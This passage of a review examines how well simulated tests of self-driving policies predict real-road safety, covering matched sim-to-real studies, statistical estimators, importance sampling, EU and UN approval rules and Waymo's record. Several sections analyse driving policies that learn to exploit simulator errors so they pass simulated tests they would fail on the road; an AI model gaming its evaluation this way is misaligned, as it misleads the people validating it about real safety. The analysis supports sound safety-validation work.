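Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests in simulation and on a full-size car. They used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to drive a Lincoln saloon at a test site in California and a simulated car in a detailed virtual copy of the site. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road, then walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

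They simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario. About 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. They chose two unsafe cases, three safe ones close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe by a wide margin, then repeated these seven cases on the track in a total of 23 runs, using a dummy on a motor-driven platform.

| | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
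|---|---|---|
| Safe in simulation | 14 | 1 |
| Unsafe in simulation | 3 | 5 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the bottom row, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy stood still, and hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In most of the other unsafe runs, the software kept switching between giving way and going first.

The run in the false-confidence cell came from a case close to unsafe ones. The smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track. In two more track runs of the same case, the car stayed more than 5 metres away, so chance probably played a part. In another case, distances ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs.

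The false-confidence rate in this table is 1 in 15, or about 7%. Even if the 15 runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 28%, but they came from only five cases, so they were not fully independent. Three of the five cases were deliberately risky, so the rate for ordinary passes might be lower. But passes are so common that even a low rate matters. If 1 in 15 applied to all the simulated passes, about 85 of them would be unsafe on the track, compared with about 16 of the roughly 26 simulated failures. Most of the unsafe scenarios would then be ones that had passed in simulation.

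Fremont and colleagues also compared trajectories. For four track runs, they entered the recorded timing into the simulator and ran it five times. The simulated and real paths differed by about 0.9 to 1.4 metres on average over the whole drive, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which could have changed its timing. The researchers conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car, which seems right.

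About eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario, and the team then completed around 25 runs in the other half. At that pace, 7,500 matched passes would take 300 half-days of driving, not counting setup.

### A scale model and its simulated twin

Small cars make it possible to run more tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a Donkey Car, an electric model one-sixteenth the size of a real car, on an 11-metre track and in a simulated copy. Three neural networks steered it at up to 5 km/h. All three had completed 50 laps on both tracks without leaving the road, so the researchers made the task harder by altering the camera images as the car drove. They applied 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each, which gave 285 pairs of one-lap runs.

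The pass rates were similar, at 31% in simulation (88 passes) and 28% on the real track (79 passes), but these totals make the simulator look more accurate than it was, because two kinds of error largely cancelled out. Stocco and colleagues analyzed 86 simulated passes and report that 25 failed on the real track, a false-confidence rate of 29%. In 21 of these, the car left the road and did not get back. The paper does not print the bottom row of the verdict table, but its totals imply that about 18 of the roughly 200 simulated failures passed on the real track.

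The car completed more laps in simulation than in reality with some effects, and fewer with others. With changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, it completed 18 of 45 simulated laps but only 7 of 45 real ones. With reduced image resolution, it completed 30 simulated laps and 35 real ones. The researchers also added patterns computed to mislead the networks. With these patterns, the car completed 4 of 36 simulated laps and 14 of 36 real ones. The researchers think the patterns work better on clean simulated images than on noisy real ones.

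This study does not meet the first condition for a matched test, because the simulated and real tests used different policies. The team trained each network design twice, once on simulated laps and once on real laps. Some of the 25 disagreements may therefore come from differences in training. The low speed and the absence of traffic also make 29% a poor estimate for a full-size car.

The experiment is more useful for showing what to compare and which tests to repeat. In normal driving without the altered images, the steering commands showed no statistically significant difference between simulation and reality, but the car's position on the road did, so comparing only the commands would have missed the difference. The real car followed a less smooth path, perhaps because of delays in its steering.

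To find the simulated passes most worth repeating on the track, the researchers measured each network's uncertainty by running it many times on the same image with random parts switched off and recording how much its steering varied. The more uncertain half of the simulated passes included 21 of the 25 tests that failed on the real vehicle. A developer with time for only 40 track tests could use such a measure to choose them, although the cut-off came from the same data and would need checking on new tests.

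### A simulator that failed a policy the road did not

Simulated tests can also produce systematic false alarms. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a real drive in simulation. In the real drive, a Volkswagen Passat travelled 450 metres along a residential street in Munich, past parked cars and round three bends. A neural network steered it from camera images while a simple controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers then reconstructed the street and the parked cars in CARLA, where the same network drove three times using CARLA's own images.

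They then replaced only the images, using Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as many small, coloured, blurred blobs fitted to photographs, and can redraw it from new positions. The network drove the route three more times with images made this way from the original recording.

| | Real street | CARLA images | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
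| Share of route completed | 100% | 20–23% | 100% |
| Time outside the driving corridor | 0% | not reported | 67.3% |

With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and crashed once. Three runs are very few. If the plain simulator and the street had the same failure rate, three failures in six runs would all fall on the simulated side 1 time in 20. But all three runs ended at about the same point on the route, which suggests a consistent cause. The street and the vehicle model stayed the same when the images changed, so the cause was almost certainly the images. A developer who relied on the plain simulator would have rejected a policy that could drive this street, or spent weeks correcting a fault it did not have.

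The simulated test with reconstructed images had the same outcome as the real one, but the car followed a different path. The simulated car was outside the corridor defined for the comparison about two-thirds of the time, by half a metre on average. It also steered more smoothly than the real car. On a narrower street, or with a pedestrian between the parked cars, half a metre could have changed the outcome. Jannussi and colleagues present the test as a preliminary validation of their tool, and it supports no more than that. Three real runs without a failure would not rule out a policy that fails half the time, since such a policy would complete all three one time in eight.

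### How often researchers make such comparisons

Matched evidence of this quality is scarce. In their October 2026 mapping of 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues count 132 that made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Many of these comparisons did not involve a car driving itself, since comparing simulated camera images with a recorded data set also counts. Only 50 of the 235 studies covered the surroundings, the sensing and the vehicle control on the real side of the comparison and included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware.

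Most studies also use only one or two kinds of measurement. Lambertenghi and colleagues sort the measurements into four families: sensor data and object detection, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 61 studies that use more than one family, only nine use at least three, and only three use all four. Testing whether unrealistic images lead to different steering, and whether the different steering leads to a collision, requires several of these measurements from the same experiment. Even measuring all four does not prove that one difference caused the next.

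Only eight studies report how often a system passed or failed or how often a driver had to take over. The mapping recommends that researchers publish the full table of verdicts for paired runs and separate routine scenarios from those near the pass limit. Outsiders can seldom build this table themselves, because 188 of the studies released neither code nor data.

### When two benchmarks agree

Comparing two simulated tests is much easier than comparing a simulated test with a real one. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for eight driving policies on NAVSIM, which moves the car along a single planned path through a recorded scene, and on Bench2Drive, the set of 220 closed-loop CARLA routes. Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from ranks instead of scores, was 0.90 between the two benchmarks, and only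 3 of the 28 pairs of policies changed order.

That is useful to a developer who wants to avoid closed-loop runs, but it is weaker evidence about safety than it appears. The part of the NAVSIM score that counts collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, compared with 0.83 for the part that measures progress along the route. One reason is that nearly all the policies scored between 98% and 99.5% on collisions, so there was little difference between them to measure. SafeDrive, the policy with the best collision score, came fifth of eight on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the scoring rules they chose report slow driving separately, so the explanation is uncertain.

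Neither benchmark involves a real vehicle. NAVSIM uses real photographs, but the car's movement through the scene is simulated. A high correlation with another simulator therefore cannot replace a correlation with the road, and correlations weaken when one links them in a chain. If test A has a correlation of r₁ with test B, and B has a correlation of r₂ with real driving, then the correlation between A and real driving can be as low as

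r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Nobody has measured how well Bench2Drive's ranking correlates with real driving. If that correlation were 0.6, the correlation between NAVSIM's ranking and real driving could be anywhere between 0.19 and 0.89, even though the two benchmarks agree closely with each other.

The same problem affects pseudo-simulation, the method behind the follow-up stage in NAVSIM's second version, because its reference was also closed-loop simulation. If its results matched a particular simulator's perfectly, it could replace that simulator using less computation, but it would also reproduce the simulator's errors.

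Both benchmarks share some of those errors. For example, neither the standard CARLA test nor NAVSIM's first version penalizes slow computation, so a policy that would react far too late on a real road could rank first in both.

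## Turning simulated and real tests into a claim about crash rates

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far a vehicle must drive on real roads to show that it rarely crashes. If a vehicle fails F times per mile on average, the chance that it drives N miles without failing is (1 − F)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, a developer needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

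(1 − F)ᴺ = 0.05

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

By the rule of three, N miles without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/N, the same limit as for matched passes. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Showing that self-driving cars match that rate takes about 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

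Testing the rate of a more frequent event takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock give 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. These distances are only enough to show that the vehicle is no worse than the average driver. It would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate is 20% lower.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. A developer who retrains the policy every month will never drive 275 million miles with one version, and so has a strong incentive to add simulated results to the real ones.

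### Correcting a real average with simulated runs

NVIDIA researchers describe one way to do this. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with n scenarios for which they have both a real and a simulated result, Fᵢ and Gᵢ. They then run k more scenarios in simulation only, with results G′ⱼ, and estimate the real average as

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σⱼ βG′ⱼ.

The estimate is the real average plus a correction, which is β times the difference between the simulated averages in the extra scenarios and the paired ones. Suppose a car's closest distance to other vehicles averages 10 metres in 500 real tests. In simulation it averages 9 metres in the same 500 scenarios and 8.5 metres in 10,000 others. The 500 scenarios were apparently a little easier than usual, so with β = 0.8 the estimate drops from 10 to 9.6 metres.

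A constant simulator error, such as adding two metres to every distance, shifts both simulated averages equally and leaves the correction unchanged. For any fixed β, the estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that both sets of scenarios are random samples of the driving that the claim is about. Track tests chosen for their small clearance are not a random sample, so they must be left out of the estimate or reweighted. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a similar correction to robots that handle objects, and picks the scenarios for its real trials uniformly at random.

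The simulator's quality determines how much the extra runs help. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With 500 pairs, 10,000 extra simulations and a squared correlation of 0.55, the factor in the middle is 1 − 0.55 × 10,000/10,500, or 0.48. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 1,050 real tests. With a squared correlation of 0.05, the gain is only about 5%.

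| Squared correlation | Variance left | Equivalent number of real tests | Same, with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 525 | 526 |
| 0.55 | 0.48 | 1,050 | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 8,750 | 50,000 |

Running more simulations soon stops helping unless the correlation between simulated and real results is very high. At a correlation of 0.55, going from 10,000 extra runs to infinitely many helps about as much as adding 60 real tests. A developer who advertises billions of simulated miles should therefore also report the correlation.

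### NVIDIA's experiment on the road

Luo and colleagues tried the method on recordings of a car driven by a learned policy on public roads. They rebuilt each scene in a simulator that generates new camera images from the recording. Each simulated clip replayed two seconds of the recording, and then the same policy drove for eight seconds. They had 138 pairs and 781 extra simulated clips from junctions, and 75 pairs and 423 extra simulated clips from curvy roads.

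The two measures were the car's distance from the nearest other road user and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. The correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9 for both, and the method cut the variance of the estimates by 69.5 to 82.9%. At junctions, the 138 real clips alone gave an average distance to the nearest road user of 10.6 metres, and combining them with simulation gave 9.6 metres. Getting the same precision from real clips alone would have taken 807 of them.

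This is a large saving, but the correlation makes the simulator look more accurate than it was for safety purposes. At junctions it was 0.995 for distance. The published variance implies that the real distances varied from clip to clip with a standard deviation of about 12 metres, so the part that the simulator fails to predict has a standard deviation of

12 × √(1 − 0.995²) ≈ 1.2 metres.

An error of that size can easily turn a collision into a pass. The correlation is so high partly because the scenes differ so much from one another. If the nearest car is 40 metres away in the recording, it will probably be about that far away in the simulation too, even if the simulated policy brakes differently.

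A second experiment had the opposite result. The researchers trained a four-legged robot's walking policy in simulation and measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 pairs of simulated and real tests. The correlation between the simulated and real results was only 0.07, so 400 extra simulations hardly reduced the variance of the estimate. The researchers then used some of the pairs to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6%, because the pairs used for training could not also be used for the estimate.

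### What a simulator exploit does to the estimate

An exploit lowers the correlation between simulated and real results, because the policy passes tests in simulation that it fails on the road. Suppose that in every 1,000 matched tests a policy has 20 real collisions, and the simulator reproduces 15 of them and adds 5 false alarms. These counts give a squared correlation of about 0.55. The developer then retrains the policy in the simulator, and it learns an exploit that hides 12 of the 15 collisions, while the real car still collides 20 times. The squared correlation falls to about 0.05, and the extra simulations become almost useless for estimating the real crash rate.

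The developer will notice this only if the pairs include situations that the policy exploits. If these situations make up 1% of scenarios, 500 random pairs will almost certainly include some. If they make up 0.1%, there is a 61% chance that the 500 pairs include none. In that case, the measured correlation remains high and the sample also misses the real failures. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the developer runs it only once and will probably get an estimate that is too low.

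Using old pairs for a new policy is worse, because it makes the estimate wrong even on average. In the same example, the old policy collides in 2% of tests both in reality and in simulation, and the retrained one collides in 2% of real tests but only 0.8% of simulated ones. If the developer keeps 500 old pairs and adds 10,000 simulations of the new policy, the best β calculated from the old pairs is about 0.71 and the estimate is

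2.0% + 0.71 × (0.8% − 2.0%) ≈ 1.15%.

The collision rate appears to have fallen by more than 40%, although the real car is no safer. The formula would also give the old correlation of 0.55, so the stated precision would not reveal the problem.

According to Luo and colleagues, a developer can use results from an earlier policy in place of simulator results, as long as they are paired with real results from the current policy. The new real results then determine the estimate, and the old ones only make it more precise. The researchers leave an extension to changing policies for future work.

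Road miles can also lose value as evidence when the software changes. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a safety researcher argues that developers should ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. His group has also studied how to allow for a change in the car or its use, but he writes that strong claims remain hard to prove. A developer can sometimes show that a change to a conventional program's parking code leaves motorway driving untouched. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, so the developer should treat the old miles as background and test the new version on a fresh random sample.

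### Why average distances do not settle the crash rate

Two policies can have the same average distance to other cars and very different crash rates. If one always stays 10 metres away, and the other stays 10.01 metres away in 999 scenarios and hits a car in the thousandth, both average 10 metres. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only averages, and they write that validation also needs measurements of the worst cases.

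Applying the method directly to crashes rarely works because the pairs contain too few of them. NVIDIA's 213 real clips last about 35 minutes in total, which is about 18 miles of driving at 30 miles per hour. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles. If no pair contains a real crash, every Fᵢ is zero and the correlation is undefined. The developer can then use only the rule of three. With 500 crash-free real tests, it gives an upper limit on the crash rate of 0.6% per scenario, however many simulations are added.

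A correlation measured in ordinary driving may not hold in a crash, because simulators model emergencies less well than steady driving. Measuring it in near misses is a compromise, since they are more common than crashes, but the correlation may already be weaker there. When Luo and colleagues used one kind of nuPlan simulation to predict another, the correlation was 0.79 for a measure of path error and only 0.43 for whether the car came within one second of a collision. The two figures come from different types of scene, so the comparison is rough. A correlation of 0.43 can reduce the variance by at most 18%.

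### Making rare crashes common

Even a perfect simulator would need an enormous number of ordinary runs to measure a very low crash rate. Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then giving each crash a smaller weight. If x stands for everything the other road users do in a test, and A for a crash, the crash rate is

P(A) = Σₓ P(A|x) × P(x).

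P(x) is how often situation x occurs in ordinary traffic, and P(A|x) is how often the tested car crashes in it. The tester draws situations from a more dangerous distribution q(x) and weights each crash by P(x)/q(x).

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary drives, and the tested car crashes in 10% of cut-ins. Ordinary testing would produce an average of one crash per million drives. If the tester makes the cut-in occur in 1 of 10 drives, 1,000 drives produce about 100 cut-ins and 10 crashes. Each crash has a weight of (1/100,000) / (1/10) = 0.0001, so the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the rate in ordinary driving.

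Choosing q(x) by hand is difficult when many vehicles move at once. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. The network sets when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous and with what probability, while all other vehicles drive as they did in recorded traffic. Most moments in traffic are harmless and don't help train the network, so the researchers discarded them, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

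One study tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. Measuring the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic but only 91,000 in learned adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 0.32% of the tests with adversarial traffic, roughly 20,000 times its rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The two rates agreed once the adversarial results were weighted to correct for this difference in traffic. A collision percentage from an adversarial test can therefore be read as a crash rate in ordinary traffic only if it includes the weights.

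Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln with the Autoware driving software on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles that the network controlled. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. Using a real car removes errors in the simulated tyres and brakes, although the traffic is still simulated.

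Finding crashes is easier than measuring their rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to the position at which it perceived another vehicle. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors. Two learned search methods, run 300 times each, produced collisions in 94.6% and 3.1% of runs. These percentages measure how well the methods find failures for engineers to study, not how often the truck would crash, because the first method in particular relied on very unlikely combinations of errors. The 2,000 collision-free runs are better evidence of the crash rate under random errors, and by the rule of three they give it an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 0.15% per run.

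### Errors that the weights cannot correct

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, and define this as having the same expected value as a test in ordinary simulated traffic. The weights correct for how often the tester creates a dangerous situation. They do not correct a mistake about what happens in it. Suppose the simulated car crashes in only 1% of the cut-ins from the earlier example, perhaps because its tyres have too much grip:

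Real rate: 1/100,000 × 10% = 1 crash in 1 million drives

Estimated rate: 1/100,000 × 1% = 1 crash in 10 million drives

A tenfold error in the crash probability causes a tenfold error in the estimated crash rate. If a policy has learned to exploit the simulator in emergencies, importance sampling can estimate its success rate from few simulated runs, but the estimate will count successes that wouldn't happen on a real road.

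The weights also cannot correct for situations that the test never creates. The estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that could lead to a crash. Feng and colleagues, for example, modelled vehicles and road layouts but not weather, so their crash rate does not include crashes on ice.

An error in P(x), the frequency of dangerous situations, passes into the estimate in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, acknowledge that simulated vehicles can drive realistically and still produce the wrong number of dangerous events. Drivers in their simulator sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the types of crash match the statistics.

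*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), by the same team, reports 2.93 crashes per million miles among the simulated human drivers, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) describes another traffic model, which produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres at a roundabout where the recorded figure was 1.21. Simulated crash rates need to match recorded ones, but in the Michigan simulator the match results partly from tuning. These rates also cover crashes among simulated people, so they do not show whether the tested policy would detect a real cyclist or brake in time.

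A simulator needs to be much more accurate to support a safety claim than to reject a policy. The Michigan team estimated that Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. If the simulator overstated this rate tenfold, the software would still crash about 100 times as often as a person, so we can be fairly confident in rejecting it. But if a policy appeared to crash half as often as a person and the simulator understated its crash rate tenfold, it would actually crash five times as often.

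A developer can reuse the dangerous test traffic after retraining a policy, as long as the new policy drives through it again. Feng and colleagues tested a second driving model in the traffic they had trained for the first, and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than with ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) warns that the test may need more runs if the new policy fails in different situations. Even then, correct weights keep the estimate right on average.

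### The strongest claim the invented report could make

The policy in the invented test report collided in 4 of 10,000 simulated scenarios. With four events, the 95% upper limit on a rate is about 9.2 divided by the number of tests, so a reader might conclude that the policy collides in less than 0.09% of such scenarios. Even this is too strong, because the developer used the same scores to select the policy, and selection makes the winner's score too good. The strongest claim that the data justify is this:

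"The policy collided in 4 of 10,000 scenarios in this version of the simulator. We used the same scenarios to choose the policy from 100 candidates. We have not measured how often it would collide on a real road."

If the developer ran the chosen policy on 10,000 new scenarios, drawn at random from a described set, and again found 4 collisions, the limit of 0.09% would be valid for that set in that simulator. A limit for real driving needs matched tests. If 500 of them, chosen at random, produced no real collisions, the developer could add: "With 95% confidence, the real vehicle would collide in no more than 0.6% of such scenarios under the conditions on our track."

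Neither figure is a crash rate per mile. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving policies, for adding up failures without explaining how often each kind of test case occurs on real roads. Suppose the developer had shown that scenarios like these come up once every 100 miles and that nearly all crashes happen in them. The original 0.04% would then mean 4 crashes per million miles, about twice the rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. The limit of 0.6% would allow 60 per million miles, about 30 times the human rate. The developer would need about 15,800 matched tests without a collision, all with the same version of the policy, to bring that limit down to the human rate using matched tests alone.

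## What approval rules require and what road records have shown

Regulators have to decide whether to trust a developer's simulator, usually with far fewer tests run both in simulation and in the real world than are needed to support a claim about crash rates. Under the most detailed rules, the developer tests the simulator and the authority mainly checks the paperwork. Road records show how well some policies later drove, but seldom whether a simulator had predicted that performance.

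### The European Union's rules for simulators

The most detailed rule in force is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles that serve a fixed area. To establish that a simulator is credible, the manufacturer validates it and describes the results in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the handbook and can choose whether to run physical tests of the complete tool.

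The manufacturer must compare the simulator with the real world, using measures such as position, speed, time to collision and when braking starts. It sets the required accuracy itself and has to justify any remaining difference. It can validate either the whole system or only separate models of the vehicle, sensors and surroundings. On a literal reading, a manufacturer could comply without any matched test of the complete policy.

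The regulation separately lists driving tests for the vehicle itself, including a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The credibility rules do not require the manufacturer to predict the results of these tests in simulation first. Doing so would provide matched simulated and physical tests with little extra effort, since the car must undergo the physical tests anyway.

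Several requirements would help expose the errors that evolved creatures exploited. The manufacturer must estimate the errors caused by time steps and rounding, and document suitable checks of the code, such as comparing its results with exact solutions or testing whether the results converge as the time steps get shorter. Sims's twitching swimmers would probably have failed such a check. The manufacturer must also vary the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic.

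That last requirement comes closest to a search for exploits, but an engineer who varies speed and friction tries far fewer variations than a policy does in training. Even if a policy could only steer left, steer right or go straight, choosing ten times a second would give it 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) possible sequences in one second.

The credibility rules do not require developers to disclose whether they trained the policy in the simulator used to test it, or how many candidates they compared there. The handbook could therefore look the same for a policy trained in the simulator for billions of steps and one that had never driven in it before the test. Adding these two questions to the form would fix this.

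The regulation also requires the manufacturer to explain why it trusts the people who validate and use the simulator, but the authority may not replace that judgement with its own. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the credibility rules unchanged. It began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, but only for cars that park themselves.

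### The new UN regulation

The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a broader text, Regulation No. 185, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It takes effect after that unless more than one-fifth of them object.

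Manufacturers will have to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. However, the regulation contains few fixed tests. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that it relies more on the company's safety management system, monitoring after launch, and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*).

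*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, quotes the paragraphs that require assessors to check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case. Because those paragraphs include real-world testing, Foretellix goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence. Coverage also measures only which situations the developer tested, so a simulator could cover every junction in a city and still give the tyres too much grip.

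A parallel UN text serves countries that do not use the approval system, such as the United States. A June 2026 amendment to this text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. After reviewing the manufacturer's evidence, the assessor can run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed clarifying that these tests may also be virtual, as long as they stay within the tool's capabilities. A virtual test run on the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat any error in that simulator.

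None of the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes addresses whether the policy was trained in the simulator used to test it. Guidance on how to apply the regulation could still cover this. The UN forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. They have not settled what qualifications assessors need, how to grade a simulator's credibility, or how large safety margins should be, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

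### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need federal approval for the driving software or its simulator before launch. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods among the possible chapters. Public comments are due by 31 July 2027, so the final guidance probably won't appear soon. NHTSA (2026) also asked for comments on the draft UN text to help decide the American position.

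Federal regulators act mostly after something has gone wrong, by investigating and overseeing recalls. A recall of driving software usually means an update, which the cars often receive before the company files the paperwork. States can also require permits, as California does.

The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act requires a self-driving vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Later regulations and guidance set the detailed rules for evidence. In the UN discussions about virtual tests, the UK and the European Commission have put forward a joint proposal based on Regulation No. 185.

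China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That short account does not cover how Chinese authorities will check a simulator or whether they will ask where the policy was trained.

### Waymo's 2021 simulations and its later road record

Waymo is one of the few companies with both a published simulated safety result and a long driverless road record. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the simulated result in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021). They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, leaving out crashes in conditions that Waymo's service did not cover. In each simulated run, they replaced one driver with Waymo's software.

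In 52 runs, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and it avoided the crash every time. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the other three, a vehicle hit the simulated car from behind and the outcome did not change.

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports an analysis of 271 million miles up to the end of June. The headline numbers from the simulations and the road look very similar.

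| | 2021 simulations | Road record to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Avoided 84 of 91 crashes (92%) | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse |
| Software | From 2021 or earlier | Several years of versions |
| Place | Chandler | Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco |
| Crashes | Fatal ones that had already happened | Serious ones involving Waymo's cars |
| Comparison | The drivers who crashed | An estimated rate for human drivers |

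The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things. The simulations tested only whether the software would avoid crashes that people had already had, while the road record also includes any new crashes the software causes, for example by stopping where a person would have driven on. If Waymo's cars avoided 92 of every 100 human crashes but had 10 new ones, they would have 18 crashes, a reduction of 82%.

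The 92% also depends on how often the software replaced each driver. It avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the one who responded. If it had replaced the responding driver in three simulations for every one in which it replaced the driver who started the crash, the same software would have avoided about 87%.

The human comparison matters even more. Every reconstructed case was a crash, so the human drivers scored zero by design. Many fatal crashes begin with a driver who is drunk, speeding or running a red light, and an ordinary sober driver in the same situation would avoid most of them too. A perfect score in the 52 starting runs is therefore a low standard.

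Waymo addressed this in a 2022 study of responding drivers, which modelled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. The model avoided 62.5% of the simulated crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%, a much smaller advantage than the first study seemed to show. More recently, Waymo has built a virtual human driver called ReD, which it likened to a behavioural crash dummy (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). Such a driver can make the comparison fairer, but its reactions need checking against real people's.

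The road record can't settle the forecast about fatal crashes either, since an average American driver would be involved in only about three deaths over 271 million miles. It is still good evidence about Waymo, because serious crashes should have been far more common if its simulators had badly overstated the safety of its policies in ordinary city driving. But Waymo also uses closed courses and phased road tests before it opens a service, so the record cannot show how much of this safety came from accurate simulation.

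### Disputes over the road statistics

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, which is enough for a fairly precise percentage if the expected number is right.

The expected number of crashes, 1,026, is an estimate, because nobody knows exactly how often people crash. Carscoops argues that Waymo's cars are probably safer than the figures suggest, because about 32% of human injury crashes go unreported while Waymo must report even minor ones. If the 1,026 covered only reported crashes, the full number would be about 1,509 and the reduction 88%. But Waymo's earlier papers already corrected the human rate for unreported injury crashes. If the new figure includes the same correction, Carscoops is counting the unreported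 crashes twice.

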